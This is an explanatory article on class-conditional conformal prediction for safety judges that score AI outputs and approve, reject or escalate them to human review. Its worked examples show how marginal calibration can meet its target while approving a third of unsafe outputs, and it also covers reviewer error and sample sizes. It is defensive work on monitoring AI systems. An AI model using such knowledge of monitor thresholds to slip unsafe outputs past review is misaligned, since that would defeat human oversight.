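# Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Safety Judges That Approve, Reject or Escalate

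## What does a conformal prediction set add to a safety judge?

A safety judge is a model that scores the safety of another model's output so that a system can approve or reject it. The output might be a chatbot's answer, a piece of code, or a command that a software agent is about to run. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that converts these scores into sets of plausible labels and bounds how often the sets miss the true label. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onward. It works with any scoring model, however accurate, and makes only one main assumption about the data. Class-conditional conformal prediction, also called label-conditional or Mondrian, is a variant that bounds the miss rate separately for truly unsafe and truly safe outputs.

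The judge gives each output an unsafe score, u, from 0 to 1, with higher scores for outputs that look more unsafe. Human reviewers label a sample of outputs as safe or unsafe, and the method treats their labels as correct. If the reviewers are wrong about some kind of output, the guarantee still covers only agreement with their labels.

A system that acts on u can make two mistakes: approving an unsafe output, or rejecting a safe one, which wastes the work and annoys whoever asked for it. Using a single cut-off, such as approving below 0.5 and rejecting above, has two problems. The same score can mean different levels of risk for different judges. Outputs that score near 0.5 might be unsafe half the time with one judge and one time in twenty with another. A single cut-off also forces a decision on every output, even when the judge is close to guessing. Conformal prediction uses human labels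 to set the cut-offs for a chosen error level, and it leaves some outputs undecided so that a person can review them.

### Calibrating a judge by hand

The common form is split conformal prediction, which keeps the data for building the model apart from the data for setting the threshold. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, give the procedure in a form that carries over directly to a judge:

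1. Hold out n outputs with trusted human labels, none of which went into training the judge. This is the calibration set.
2. For each of them, compute a nonconformity score, 1 − p(y|x), where x is the output, y is its true label and p(y|x) is the probability that the judge gives to that label. A high score means that the true label looked implausible to the judge.
3. Choose α, the permitted rate of misses, and sort the scores. The threshold q is the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
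4. For a new output, whose label nobody knows yet, compute the score that each label would have. Keep every label whose score does not exceed q. The labels that remain are the prediction set.

If the judge assigns probability u to "unsafe" and 1 − u to "safe", a truly unsafe output has nonconformity 1 − u and a truly safe one has nonconformity u. The coverage guarantee holds even if u is not an accurate probability. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova, 2026) uses the same score to accept or reject passport photographs, and it treats its classifier's outputs only as scores because the training method may have distorted the probabilities.

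Here is an invented calibration set of 19 outputs, 14 of them safe and 5 unsafe.

| Human label | Unsafe scores u | Nonconformity of the true label |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.11, 0.13, 0.16, 0.21, 0.27, 0.34, 0.42, 0.55, 0.71 | the same numbers |
| Unsafe | 0.96, 0.90, 0.81, 0.62, 0.36 | 0.04, 0.10, 0.19, 0.38, 0.64 |

With α = 0.10, k = ⌈20 × 0.90⌉ = 18. The 18th smallest of the 19 pooled nonconformity scores is 0.64, so q = 0.64. The label "safe" stays in the set when u is at most 0.64, and "unsafe" stays when 1 − u is at most 0.64, or u is at least 0.36. The single threshold q therefore gives two thresholds on the unsafe score u: an approval threshold t_U = 0.36, below which calibration rules out "unsafe", and a rejection threshold t_S = 0.64, above which it rules out "safe". Both labels stay in the set when u is between these thresholds, as it is for four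 of the 19 calibration outputs.

Lowering α widens the band. At α = 0.05, k is 19, q is 0.71, and six of the 19 outputs fall between the thresholds. At α = 0.04, k is 20, but there is no 20th score. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity, so every label stays in every set and the judge cannot approve or reject any output. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova note that at α = 0.10 this happens with fewer than nine calibration scores.

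An equivalent way to run the last step is to compute a p-value for each candidate label, which makes clearer what "ruled out" means. The p-value is the number of calibration scores at least as large as the new output's score under that label, plus one for the new output itself, divided by n + 1. The label stays if its p-value exceeds α. For example, an output with u = 0.30 would score 0.30 if it were safe. Six calibration scores are at least that large, so the p-value is 7/20, or 0.35. If the output were unsafe, it would score 0.70. Only one calibration score is at least that large, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and the unsafe label is ruled out. This means the output would be an unusually poor fit if it were unsafe. The procedure never computes the probability that the output is unsafe, so the result doesn't show that this probability is below 10%.

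### Why the true label is in the set 90% of the time

Conformal prediction assumes only that the data are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) defines a sequence of random variables as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a finite set, even though those are not independent. If a team shuffles one week's logged outputs, labels the first 500 to set the thresholds and applies them to the rest, the shuffle makes that week's data exchangeable, but it doesn't guarantee that the next week's outputs are exchangeable with them.

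The judge also has to be fixed before calibration starts. A model tends to fit its training examples better than new ones, so nonconformity scores from training data would be too low, and so would q.

Adding the nonconformity score of a new output's true label to the 19 calibration scores in the example gives 20 scores. Under exchangeability, every ordering of these scores is equally likely, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, ignoring ties. The true label is in the prediction set exactly when its score does not exceed the 18th smallest calibration score. This means that at most 17 calibration scores are below it, so its rank among the 20 is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20 = 0.90. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because k is rounded up.

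The formula for k uses n + 1 because the new output is ranked along with the n calibration outputs. With 20 calibration outputs there are 21 ranks, so reaching 90% requires the 19th smallest score, since 19/21 is about 0.905. The 18th smallest would be enough if only the 20 calibration outputs counted, but 18/21 is about 0.857.

Ties between scores can only raise coverage, but they can raise it above the usual upper bound. Campos and colleagues give that bound as 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). Angelopoulos and colleagues add the probability that the new score ties with one of the others. Their version looks right for a judge, since one that gives whole-number grades will produce ties constantly.

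The 0.90 probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new output. A team that happens to get an easy calibration set will set its threshold too low, and its coverage may stay below 0.90 until it changes the threshold.

The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the judge. Suppose a judge draws u uniformly at random without reading the output. With a large calibration set and α = 0.10, q is close to 0.90, so the prediction set contains both labels for any u between 0.10 and 0.90, and 80% of outputs go to a person. Coverage is still 90%. Conformal prediction therefore does not make a judge better at telling safe from unsafe. A better judge produces smaller sets, so fewer cases are left undecided.

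### Four sets and what to do with them

Two labels allow four prediction sets. The second and third columns of the table use the 19 scores above, at two values of α.

| Prediction set | Unsafe score at α = 0.10 | Unsafe score at α = 0.20 | Usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| {safe} | below 0.36 | 0.42 or below | approve |
| {unsafe} | above 0.64 | 0.58 or above | reject |
| both labels | 0.36 to 0.64 | never | escalate to a human |
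| neither label | never | between 0.42 and 0.58 | needs a stated policy |

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova use the same mapping for photographs, but an undecided case leads to a new photograph instead of a review. They treat the empty set the same as the set with both labels.

In the example, the set is empty for an output with u = 0.50 because α = 0.20 permits so many misses that the threshold q drops to 0.42, and neither label fits well enough to be included. When both labels share one threshold and their probabilities sum to 1, a given calibration can produce ambiguous sets if q is at least 0.5 or empty sets if q is lower, but never both.

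*Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) treats both two-label sets and empty sets as refusals to predict. It attributes two labels to ambiguity, where the input is near the boundary between the classes, and no labels to novelty, where the input is unlike anything in the data. I would not rely on this distinction, appealing as it is, for a judge with a single score. In the example, the empty sets sit in the middle of the scale, where the ambiguous ones sat at the stricter α, and a strange output could still get a score of 0.01.

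I garbled the last sentence. It should read: "The distinction does not carry over to a judge with a single score. In the example, the empty sets fall in the middle of the scale, where the ambiguous sets fell at the stricter α, and a strange output could still score 0.01."

Sending empty sets to a human is the cautious policy. The alternative is to choose the label with the lower nonconformity score, but at α = 0.20 that would approve an output with u = 0.45, even though calibration had ruled out "safe" for it.

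Coverage also differs from the accuracy of the automatic decisions. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues point out that a set with both labels is always correct and an empty set is always an error. Suppose coverage is exactly 90%, no sets are empty and 40% contain both labels. The 10% of sets that miss the true label must then all be among the 60% with a single label, so the error rate among automatic decisions is 0.10/0.60, or about 17%.

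### Marginal and class-conditional coverage

The rank argument establishes marginal coverage: the probability, over all outputs together, that the prediction set contains the true label. Writing C(X) for the prediction set of a random output X with true label Y, the requirement is

P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

Class-conditional coverage is the same probability computed separately within each true label. It allows a different permitted miss rate for each, α_U among truly unsafe outputs and α_S among truly safe ones:

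P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = unsafe) ≥ 1 − α_U and P(Y ∈ C(X) | Y = safe) ≥ 1 − α_S.

Vovk (2018), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives two reasons for wanting more than marginal validity. First, a predictor with a nominal 5% error rate might err 10% of the time for men and never for women, so the 5% rate describes neither group. Second, some errors can do more harm than others. Discarding a real email usually does more damage than letting spam through, so it makes little sense for a spam filter to use the same error level for both.

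Coverage for each individual output would be a stronger guarantee than coverage for each label, but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee it for every data distribution and still produce informative prediction sets. Coverage for each label is feasible because a calibration set can contain many examples of each label.

Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer set out the general framework in *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), building on 2003 work by Vovk and others. A rule called a taxonomy assigns every example to a category, and the method compares a new example only with calibration examples in the same category. According to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), the "Mondrian taxonomy" is named after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose best-known canvases consist of separate rectangles. When the category is the true label, the method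 gives class-conditional coverage, with a separate threshold for each class. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021) uses this version in robot warning systems to limit missed warnings, so the class that matters is "unsafe".

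## What does each kind of coverage promise about unsafe outputs?

Marginal coverage is a weighted average of two other numbers, the coverage of unsafe outputs and the coverage of safe ones. If π is the prevalence, the share of outputs that are truly unsafe, then

marginal coverage = π × unsafe coverage + (1 − π) × safe coverage.

When π is small, unsafe coverage hardly affects marginal coverage. Suppose 5% of outputs are unsafe and a judge returns the set {safe} for everything. It covers all the safe outputs and none of the unsafe ones, so its marginal coverage is 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 95%. This judge meets a 95% target while approving every unsafe output. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (Ding, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical version of the problem. A system for reading head scans produces sets that contain the right diagnosis at least 90%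 of the time, but the sets list only common, fairly harmless conditions and never include a brain haemorrhage.

A marginal guarantee limits unsafe misses when unsafe outputs are common enough. The unsafe outputs that the sets miss are a subset of all the outputs they miss, so the miss rate among unsafe outputs is at most α/π, where π is the prevalence of unsafe outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive this bound for groups of inputs, and the same step works for a label. With α = 5%, the bound is 25% at a prevalence of 20%, but 100% at a prevalence of 5%, where it provides no protection. To hold unsafe misses to 5% with this bound at 5% prevalence, a team would need α = 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

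Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov (2026), in *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening*, rearrange the weighted average to show that, when marginal coverage is exactly on target, the rare class's shortfall equals the common class's surplus multiplied by the ratio of the common class's size to the rare class's. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, that ratio is 95/5 = 19, so each percentage point of coverage above target for safe outputs puts coverage of unsafe outputs 19 points below target. They acknowledge that this is arithmetic and doesn't predict how large the surplus will be. On one drug-toxicity dataset, they measured 4.2% coverage of the rare toxic class against a 90% target.

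### A judge that meets its target and approves a third of unsafe outputs

Suppose a judge scores 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are unsafe. Its unsafe score s can be any real number. Scores for safe outputs follow N(0,1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Scores for unsafe outputs follow N(2.5,1), so they are usually higher, but the two groups overlap. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) uses nearly the same set-up, with the same 95/5 split but means two standard deviations apart.

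This judge also turns each score into an accurate probability that the output is unsafe. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "unsafe" are 2.5s − 6.07, and the probability reaches 50% at s = 2.43. The calibration set is large enough that sampling error in the thresholds doesn't matter.

The nonconformity score is again 1 minus the probability of the label. A single threshold then gives two cut-offs at equal distances from 2.43: "safe" stays in the set up to 2.43 − d, and "unsafe" stays from 2.43 + d upward. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, marginal coverage is 95% when

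0.05 × Φ(0.07 − d) + 0.95 × Φ(2.43 − d) = 0.95.

The solution is d = 0.375, which puts the cut-offs at 2.05 and 2.80. A label stays in the set only if its probability is at least 72%.

| Prediction set | Unsafe score | Truly safe outputs | Truly unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| {safe} | up to 2.05 | 9,310 | 164 |
| neither label | between 2.05 and 2.80 | 166 | 146 |
| {unsafe} | 2.80 or above | 24 | 190 |
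| Total | | 9,500 | 500 |

The sets contain the true label for 9,310 + 190 = 9,500 outputs, exactly 95%. They cover 98% of safe outputs and 38% of unsafe ones, so a 3-point surplus in the safe class offsets a 57-point shortfall in the unsafe class. Even if a human reviews every empty set, the system approves 164 of the 500 unsafe outputs, a false approval rate of 33%.

The table has no ambiguous sets, although the two groups overlap. A judge that always picked the more probable label would be right 96.9% of the time, which already exceeds the 95% target. Calibration therefore lowers coverage toward 95% by leaving out labels, and 3.1% of the sets end up empty.

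A team that looked only at the usual summary figures would miss the problem. Of the 9,688 sets with one label, only 188 (1.9%) are wrong. The formula of Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues gives the same rate after subtracting the share of empty sets from α: (0.050 − 0.031)/0.969. The team would see 95% coverage and 98% accuracy on automatic decisions, and would have to split the results by true label to find the 164 approvals of unsafe outputs.

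The judge's probabilities are perfect in this example, so errors in them can't explain why the sets leave out "unsafe". Sadinle and colleagues prove that if the true probabilities are known, applying one cut-off to all of them gives the smallest average set size for a given marginal coverage. The sets in the table are therefore the smallest possible, on average, for their marginal coverage. Leaving out "unsafe" shrinks the sets with little loss of marginal coverage, because few outputs are unsafe and each one counts the same as a safe output.

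Tursunbadalov and Tursunbadalov point out that temperature scaling would not help either. This common correction rescales a model's probabilities by dividing its log-odds by a constant. With two labels, the division leaves the nonconformity scores in the same order, so marginal calibration produces the same sets as before.

Correcting the probabilities for prevalence can even make unsafe coverage worse. Suppose the judge had learned from a balanced dataset and computed its probabilities as if half of all outputs were unsafe. Those probabilities would be much too high for this traffic, but the nonconformity scores of safe and unsafe outputs would have identical distributions, so one pooled threshold would cover 95% of each class. Correcting the probabilities would cut unsafe coverage to 38%. The exact match depends on the two normal curves having the same width, so it would be unwise to count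 on it with a real judge. Marginal calibration can therefore protect the unsafe class, but it guarantees coverage only across all outputs together.

### Policies for empty sets

The judge needs a rule for handling the 312 empty sets. One option is to use the more probable label. Sadinle and colleagues also suggest accretive completion, which gradually relaxes the thresholds until no sets are empty, adding as little ambiguity as possible. They recommend it when finding the ambiguous cases matters. They also note that empty sets may indicate that the classes are separated well enough to allow a stricter coverage target. In this example, relaxing the shared cut-off from 72% to 50% removes the empty sets and leads to the same decisions as picking the more probable label.

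| Policy for empty sets | Unsafe outputs approved automatically | Safe outputs rejected automatically | Human reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 164 | 24 | 312 |
| Reject | 164 | 190 | 0 |
| Pick the more probable label | 236 | 72 | 0 |
| Approve | 310 | 24 | 0 |

Escalating outputs with empty sets looks worthwhile, since 47% of them are unsafe, compared with 5% of all outputs. Rejecting them protects users equally well without any reviews, but loses 166 more safe outputs. No policy for empty sets gets below 164 false approvals, because those outputs have the set {safe} and the system approves them regardless of the policy. Reducing that number requires a lower approval threshold.

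### The bound on false approvals

Class-conditional coverage limits false approvals directly. The system approves an output only if its prediction set is {safe}, and that set does not contain "unsafe". For a truly unsafe output, approval therefore means that the set has missed the true label:

P(approve | unsafe) ≤ P("unsafe" is not in the set | unsafe) ≤ α_U.

The first inequality follows from the approval rule, and the second is the coverage guarantee for the unsafe class. Neither inequality depends on prevalence. The same argument with the labels swapped bounds the false rejection rate by α_S. Vovk describes this as controlling the set-prediction versions of false positive and false negative rates.

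In the running example, α_U = 5% puts the approval threshold at t_U = 2.5 − 1.645 = 0.855, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its mean. The system now approves 25 of the 500 unsafe outputs instead of 164.

The bound depends only on the threshold for the unsafe class. Vovk gives a similar one-sided rule for spam filters. The filter marks a message as spam only if the p-value for "email" is at or below a chosen level, so the probability of marking a real email as spam is at most that level. Similarly, a safety judge can approve an output only when the p-value for "unsafe" is at or below α_U. The team can then choose the rejection threshold on other grounds.

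Covering each class at 95% also guarantees 95% marginal coverage, as Ding and colleagues note, because marginal coverage is a weighted average of the coverage in each class. With different error levels for the two classes, marginal coverage is at least 1 − πα_U − (1 − π)α_S. If α_U = 1%, α_S = 10% and 5% of outputs are unsafe, this lower bound is 90.45%. A team that sets a much lower error level for unsafe outputs than for safe ones may therefore report lower marginal coverage than the judge that approved a third of the unsafe outputs.

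Class-conditional sets can also be empty. This happens when t_U is above t_S, which in the example requires an error level above 10.6% if both classes use the same level. The policy for empty sets matters less for safety here than it did with marginal sets, because an empty set for an unsafe output excludes "unsafe" and is therefore one of the errors that α_U limits. Approving every empty set could raise the false approval rate, but only up to α_U. Rejecting them all keeps the false rejection rate within α_S.

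If a system approves outputs with ambiguous sets, the coverage guarantee doesn't limit how many unsafe outputs get through, because those sets still contain "unsafe". A system that automatically approves whatever reviewers haven't reached after an hour would therefore lose the bound, even with perfect calibration.

### Coverage, detection and the risk in approved outputs

An unsafe output counts as covered if the judge rejects it or escalates it because the prediction set is ambiguous, so coverage can be higher than the detection rate. With α_U and α_S both at 5%, the thresholds in the example are t_U = 0.855 and t_S = 1.645. The judge then approves 25 of the 500 unsafe outputs, escalates 73 and rejects 402. Unsafe coverage is 95%, but the judge identifies only 80% of unsafe outputs without help.

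The gap between coverage and detection can be much wider. Marginal calibration at α = 0.25%, the level needed earlier to guarantee that at most 5% of unsafe outputs are missed, happens to give almost the same approval threshold in this example (0.849), but its rejection threshold rises to 4.01. It covers 95.1% of unsafe outputs but rejects only 33 of the 500, leaving nearly all the rest to human reviewers. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this kind of strategy trivial because it protects a group only by being more conservative everywhere.

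The false approval rate also differs from the risk that remains in an approved output. The first starts from unsafe outputs and gives the share that the system approves. The second starts from approved outputs and gives the share that are unsafe. If a_U and a_S are the shares of unsafe and safe outputs that the system approves, Bayes' rule gives

P(unsafe | approved) = π × a_U / (π × a_U + (1 − π) × a_S).

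With t_U = 0.855, the system approves 5% of unsafe outputs (a_U) and 80.4% of safe ones (a_S). At 5% prevalence, it approves 25 unsafe and 7,636 safe outputs, so about 0.3% of approved outputs are unsafe. If half of the 10,000 outputs were unsafe, with the same score distributions, the false approval rate would still be 5%, but the system would approve 250 unsafe and 4,019 safe outputs, so 5.9% of approved outputs would be unsafe.

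If a judge's scores are unrelated to safety, a low α_U does not make the approved outputs safer than the original traffic. Calibrated at α_U = 5%, the system would approve 5% of unsafe outputs and 5% of safe ones, so the proportion of unsafe outputs would be the same after approval as before. If half the original outputs were unsafe, half the approved ones would be too.

The share of unsafe outputs among approvals can also make a weak system look good. Under marginal calibration, 164 of the 9,474 approved outputs were unsafe, or 1.7%. Someone who receives a single approved output may find that rate acceptable, but a team trying to stop rare but severe harms would care more that the system approved a third of the unsafe outputs.

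### Reviewer error

The bound on α_U covers only approvals that no human has checked. Reviewers can also pass unsafe outputs. If they miss a share r of the unsafe outputs that reach them, then

total miss rate = P(approve | unsafe) + r × P(escalate | unsafe).

The next table applies invented values of r to the 500 unsafe outputs. Empty sets are escalated under marginal calibration, and both classes have an error level of 5% under class-conditional calibration.

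| Reviewer miss rate r | Total missed, marginal | Total missed, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 164 (33%) | 25 (5%) |
| 10% | 178 (36%) | 32 (6.5%) |
| 30% | 207 (41%) | 47 (9.4%) |

Class-conditional calibration still does far better, but α_U = 5% no longer means that 5% of unsafe outputs reach users. To limit the total to 5%, a team has to set α_U lower to allow for the unsafe outputs its reviewers approve. With r = 10% and the rejection threshold still at 1.645, α_U has to be about 3.4%.

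Lowering α_U can't stop every unsafe output from getting through, though. In the example, 98 of the 500 unsafe outputs score below the rejection threshold, so the judge doesn't reject them automatically. If the system approved nothing and sent all 98 to reviewers who miss 30%, about 29 would still get through, or 5.9% of the unsafe outputs. To bring the total below 5%, the team would need better reviewers or a lower rejection threshold, and a lower threshold would also reject more safe outputs.

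The right value of r is hard to know. Reviewers see the outputs that were difficult for the judge, and these may be difficult for people too, so a miss rate measured on a random sample of unsafe outputs could underestimate r. If the same people labelled the calibration set, any kind of harm they consistently overlook is labelled safe, so it raises neither the measured r nor the measured false approval rate.

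## How are the two thresholds calibrated, and how many unsafe examples are needed?

The thresholds in the last example came from two known normal curves, but a team with a real judge has to estimate t_U and t_S from labelled outputs. When prevalence is low, few of those outputs are unsafe. The number of unsafe examples limits how small α_U can be and affects how far the actual false approval rate is likely to differ from α_U.

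### The algorithm for two labels

*Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention* (2026) writes out Mondrian calibration for two labels, with one quantile computed from the truly unsafe calibration outputs and one from the truly safe ones. When the judge produces a single unsafe score u, both quantiles become thresholds on u:

```
A = unsafe scores of the truly unsafe calibration outputs, sorted low to high
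B = unsafe scores of the truly safe calibration outputs, sorted low to high

r = floor( α_U × (length(A) + 1) )
t_U = A[r] if r ≥ 1, otherwise −∞

k = ceiling( (1 − α_S) × (length(B) + 1) )
t_S = B[k] if k ≤ length(B), otherwise +∞

for each new output with unsafe score u:
    set = {}
    if u ≥ t_U, add "unsafe" to set
    if u ≤ t_S, add "safe" to set
    if set = {safe}: approve
    else if set = {unsafe}: reject
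    else: escalate
```

The threshold for safe outputs needs no conversion, because their nonconformity score is u itself. For unsafe outputs, the nonconformity score is 1 − u, and the procedure takes the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α_U)⌉ and n is the number of unsafe examples. Since 1 − u falls as u rises, this corresponds to the k-th largest value of u among those examples, which is also the r-th smallest, where r = n + 1 − k = ⌊α_U(n + 1)⌋. Vovk uses the same rank in his rule for spam filters.

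The 19 outputs calibrated by hand earlier included 14 safe and 5 unsafe ones. With α_S = 10%, k is 14, so t_S is the highest safe score, 0.71. With α_U = 10%, r is 0.6 rounded down to 0, so the system cannot approve anything. Raising α_U to 20% makes r equal 1, so t_U is the lowest unsafe score, 0.36. Marginal calibration at α = 10% gave the same approval threshold on the same data, but approving everything that scores below the lowest of five unsafe examples guarantees only that the false approval rate is at most 1/6, or about 17%.

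### Why the bound holds within the unsafe class

The proof applies the earlier rank argument to unsafe outputs alone. Suppose the calibration set contains n truly unsafe outputs and the next output is also unsafe. If the whole sequence is exchangeable, so are these n + 1 outputs, because reordering only the unsafe ones still reorders the sequence. If there are no ties, the new output's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.

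The system can approve an unsafe output only if its score is below t_U, the r-th smallest of the n unsafe calibration scores. At most r − 1 calibration scores are then lower, so the new score has rank r or less. This has probability r/(n + 1), which is at most α_U because r is α_U(n + 1) rounded down. The bound holds for every value of n, so it also holds when the number of unsafe outputs in the sample is random. Swapping the labels proves the corresponding bound for safe outputs.

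Vovk compared marginal and label-conditional calibration on Spambase, a collection of 4,601 messages, using a boosted-tree classifier and eight random splits. At a 5% error level, marginal calibration left the true label out of the prediction set for an average of 3.6% of real emails and 9.1% of spam. With label-conditional calibration, the averages were 5.1% and 5.2%.

A team can run a similar check with p-values. According to *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016), validity means that, given the true label, the p-value for that label is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. On fresh, truly unsafe outputs, the p-values for "unsafe" should therefore be evenly spread, apart from the steps that a finite calibration set creates. Too many p-values near 0 would mean too many false approvals. In Vovk's plots, marginal calibration looked roughly valid for each class over most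 of the range but failed at the low end, where the p-values determine which labels to rule out.

### One-sided calibration in robot warning systems

Neither the calculation of t_U nor the proof of its bound uses safe outputs, so a team with a one-sided target can calibrate with unsafe examples alone. It can also set t_S to infinity, so that the system never rejects anything automatically. The team still needs some labelled safe outputs to estimate how many safe outputs will go to review.

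In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo and colleagues used one-sided calibration for a system that warns drivers when another road user is about to come too close. The existing model Trajectron++ predicted how nearby road users would move. The score was the predicted distance to the car, adjusted so that hazards along its direction of travel counted as closer. A situation counted as unsafe if the true future distance fell below a limit. The algorithm used the ranks of scores from past unsafe situations to decide when to warn, so that the share of unsafe situations without a warning stayed below a target.

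Trajectories from one driving scene resemble each other, so the researchers drew only one from each scene. The nuScenes dataset supplied 952 scenes and a Lyft dataset about 16,000, but calibration used only 50 to 70 unsafe examples from nuScenes and about 50 from Lyft. Averaged over 100 random splits, the miss rate was within 1 or 2 percentage points of the target. On nuScenes, the system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe situations. Deleting safe examples to raise the proportion of unsafe ones in the calibration data did not qualitatively change the results, as expected from the proof.

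Their test on robot grasping is closer to a safety judge, because the score was a neural network's estimated probability that a grasp would succeed. With a 5% target, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and gave false alarms on 11% of successful ones. Relaxing the target to 10% cut false alarms to 4%. When the researchers replaced the network's estimate with random noise, the miss rate stayed within the bound, but the system gave false alarms on 90% to 95% of successful grasps.

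*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs even less data and is designed for datasets with around 25 unsafe examples. A person watches a robot, often in simulation, and stops it when its behaviour becomes unsafe. The system then warns whenever the robot comes close enough to a state in which someone stopped it before. Because the score is the distance to the nearest such state, the same examples can define the score and calibrate it, without holding any out. A safety judge built this way would have to score outputs by their similarity to known unsafe ones, which rules out most existing judges.

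### The smallest usable sample

The system can approve something only if r is at least 1, which means α_U(n + 1) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ (1 − α_U)/α_U.

A finite threshold for the unsafe class requires at least 19 unsafe examples for α_U = 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the system approves nothing. Similarly, with too few safe examples, the system cannot automatically reject anything.

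With exactly 19 examples, t_U is the lowest unsafe score, so a single label can determine the threshold. If a reviewer mistakenly marks an ordinary safe output as unsafe, t_U may drop close to zero, and nearly everything would then go to review. At α_U = 5%, r stays at 1 until there are 39 examples, so each example added before the 39th either lowers t_U or leaves it unchanged. With 38 examples, the average false approval rate is 1/39, or 2.6%, which is stricter than the 5% target. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the exact formula for this extra strictness, which comes entirely from rounding and disappears as the sample grows.

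A randomised rule could approve some outputs with fewer than 19 examples. With nine unsafe examples, an unsafe output has a 10% chance of scoring below all of them. If the system tossed a coin to decide whether to approve each output that scored that low, its false approval rate would be 5%. However, Luo and colleagues prove that any warning rule based only on the order of the scores has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)α, which is 50% here. A team would also have trouble explaining why a coin toss decided whether anyone checked a harmful output.

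### How far one calibration can stray

Like marginal coverage, the bound of α_U holds on average over calibration sets, so a single calibration can fail to meet it. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) points out that once a team has calibrated, coverage has a fixed underlying value drawn from a Beta distribution.

To see where the Beta distribution comes from, suppose scores are continuous and outputs are independent draws from one source. Give each unsafe output a percentile, meaning the share of all truly unsafe outputs that score lower. The percentiles of randomly drawn unsafe outputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The actual false approval rate is the percentile of t_U, so it is the r-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. That quantity follows a Beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r. Its mean is r/(n + 1), and its standard deviation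 is approximately

√(α_U(1 − α_U)/(n + 2)).

At α_U = 5%, the standard deviation of the false approval rate across calibrations is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 unsafe examples and 0.7 with 1,000. With only 19 examples, the standard deviation is 4.8 points, and about one calibration in seven gives a false approval rate above 10%, twice the target.

In Vovk's Spambase experiment, the error rate on spam under label-conditional calibration averaged 5.2% but ranged from 2.9% to 7.9% across the eight splits. The calibration and test sets each held roughly 390 spam messages. Random variation in each set contributes a standard deviation of about 1.1 points, so the observed spread reflects both measurement error from the test set and real differences between thresholds.

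Luo and colleagues' results don't show that individual calibrations stay close to the target, although they call the variance across their random splits very low. On the Lyft data with a 6% target, the variance was 0.0014, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, more than half the target. At a 2% target, the standard deviation was 3.1 points, larger than the target. These results are about what the theory predicts, since the Beta formula gives 3.3 points for 50 unsafe examples at a 6% target.

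How much this matters depends on who relies on the guarantee. Luo and colleagues argue that it can reassure an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one dangerous situation, but may be less reassuring to a company with a large fleet, whose failures could be correlated. A team running a safety judge is more like the company because it applies the same threshold to every output. If that threshold is too high, the team will approve too many unsafe outputs every day until it recalibrates.

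### Calibrating with 95% confidence

A stricter procedure chooses r so that the actual false approval rate is at most α_U in, say, 95% of calibrations. Let a be the score below which exactly a share α_U of all truly unsafe outputs fall. The false approval rate exceeds α_U only if t_U is above a, which means that fewer than r of the n unsafe examples scored below a. The number that did so follows a binomial distribution, so

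P(false approval rate > α_U) = P(Binomial(n, α_U) ≤ r − 1).

The team picks the largest r that keeps this probability at or below δ, the permitted chance of a bad calibration. Vovk derives this result for split conformal prediction and notes that his one-sided rule for spam has the same type of guarantee. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, reach the same formula through Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits the more serious error and then minimizes the other. They call their procedure an umbrella algorithm because it works with any classifier that produces a score.

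The smallest sample again corresponds to r = 1. All n unsafe examples score above a with probability (1 − α_U)^n, and this must be no greater than δ:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α_U).

With δ = 5%, this requires 59 unsafe examples for a 5% bound and 299 for a 1% bound. A looser bound or lower confidence requires fewer examples. A 10% bound with 95% confidence takes 29, and a 5% bound with 90% confidence takes 45, although the paper swaps these two results.

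The next table compares the two ways of choosing r when α_U = 5%. Under the ordinary rule, one calibration in 20 gives a false approval rate above the value in the third column.

| Unsafe examples | r, ordinary rule | Exceeded by 1 calibration in 20 | r, 95% confidence | Average false approval rate with that r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 14.6% | none | nothing approved |
| 59 | 3 | 10.3% | 1 | 1.7% |
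| 100 | 5 | 8.9% | 2 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 15 | 7.2% | 9 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 6.2% | 39 | 3.9% |

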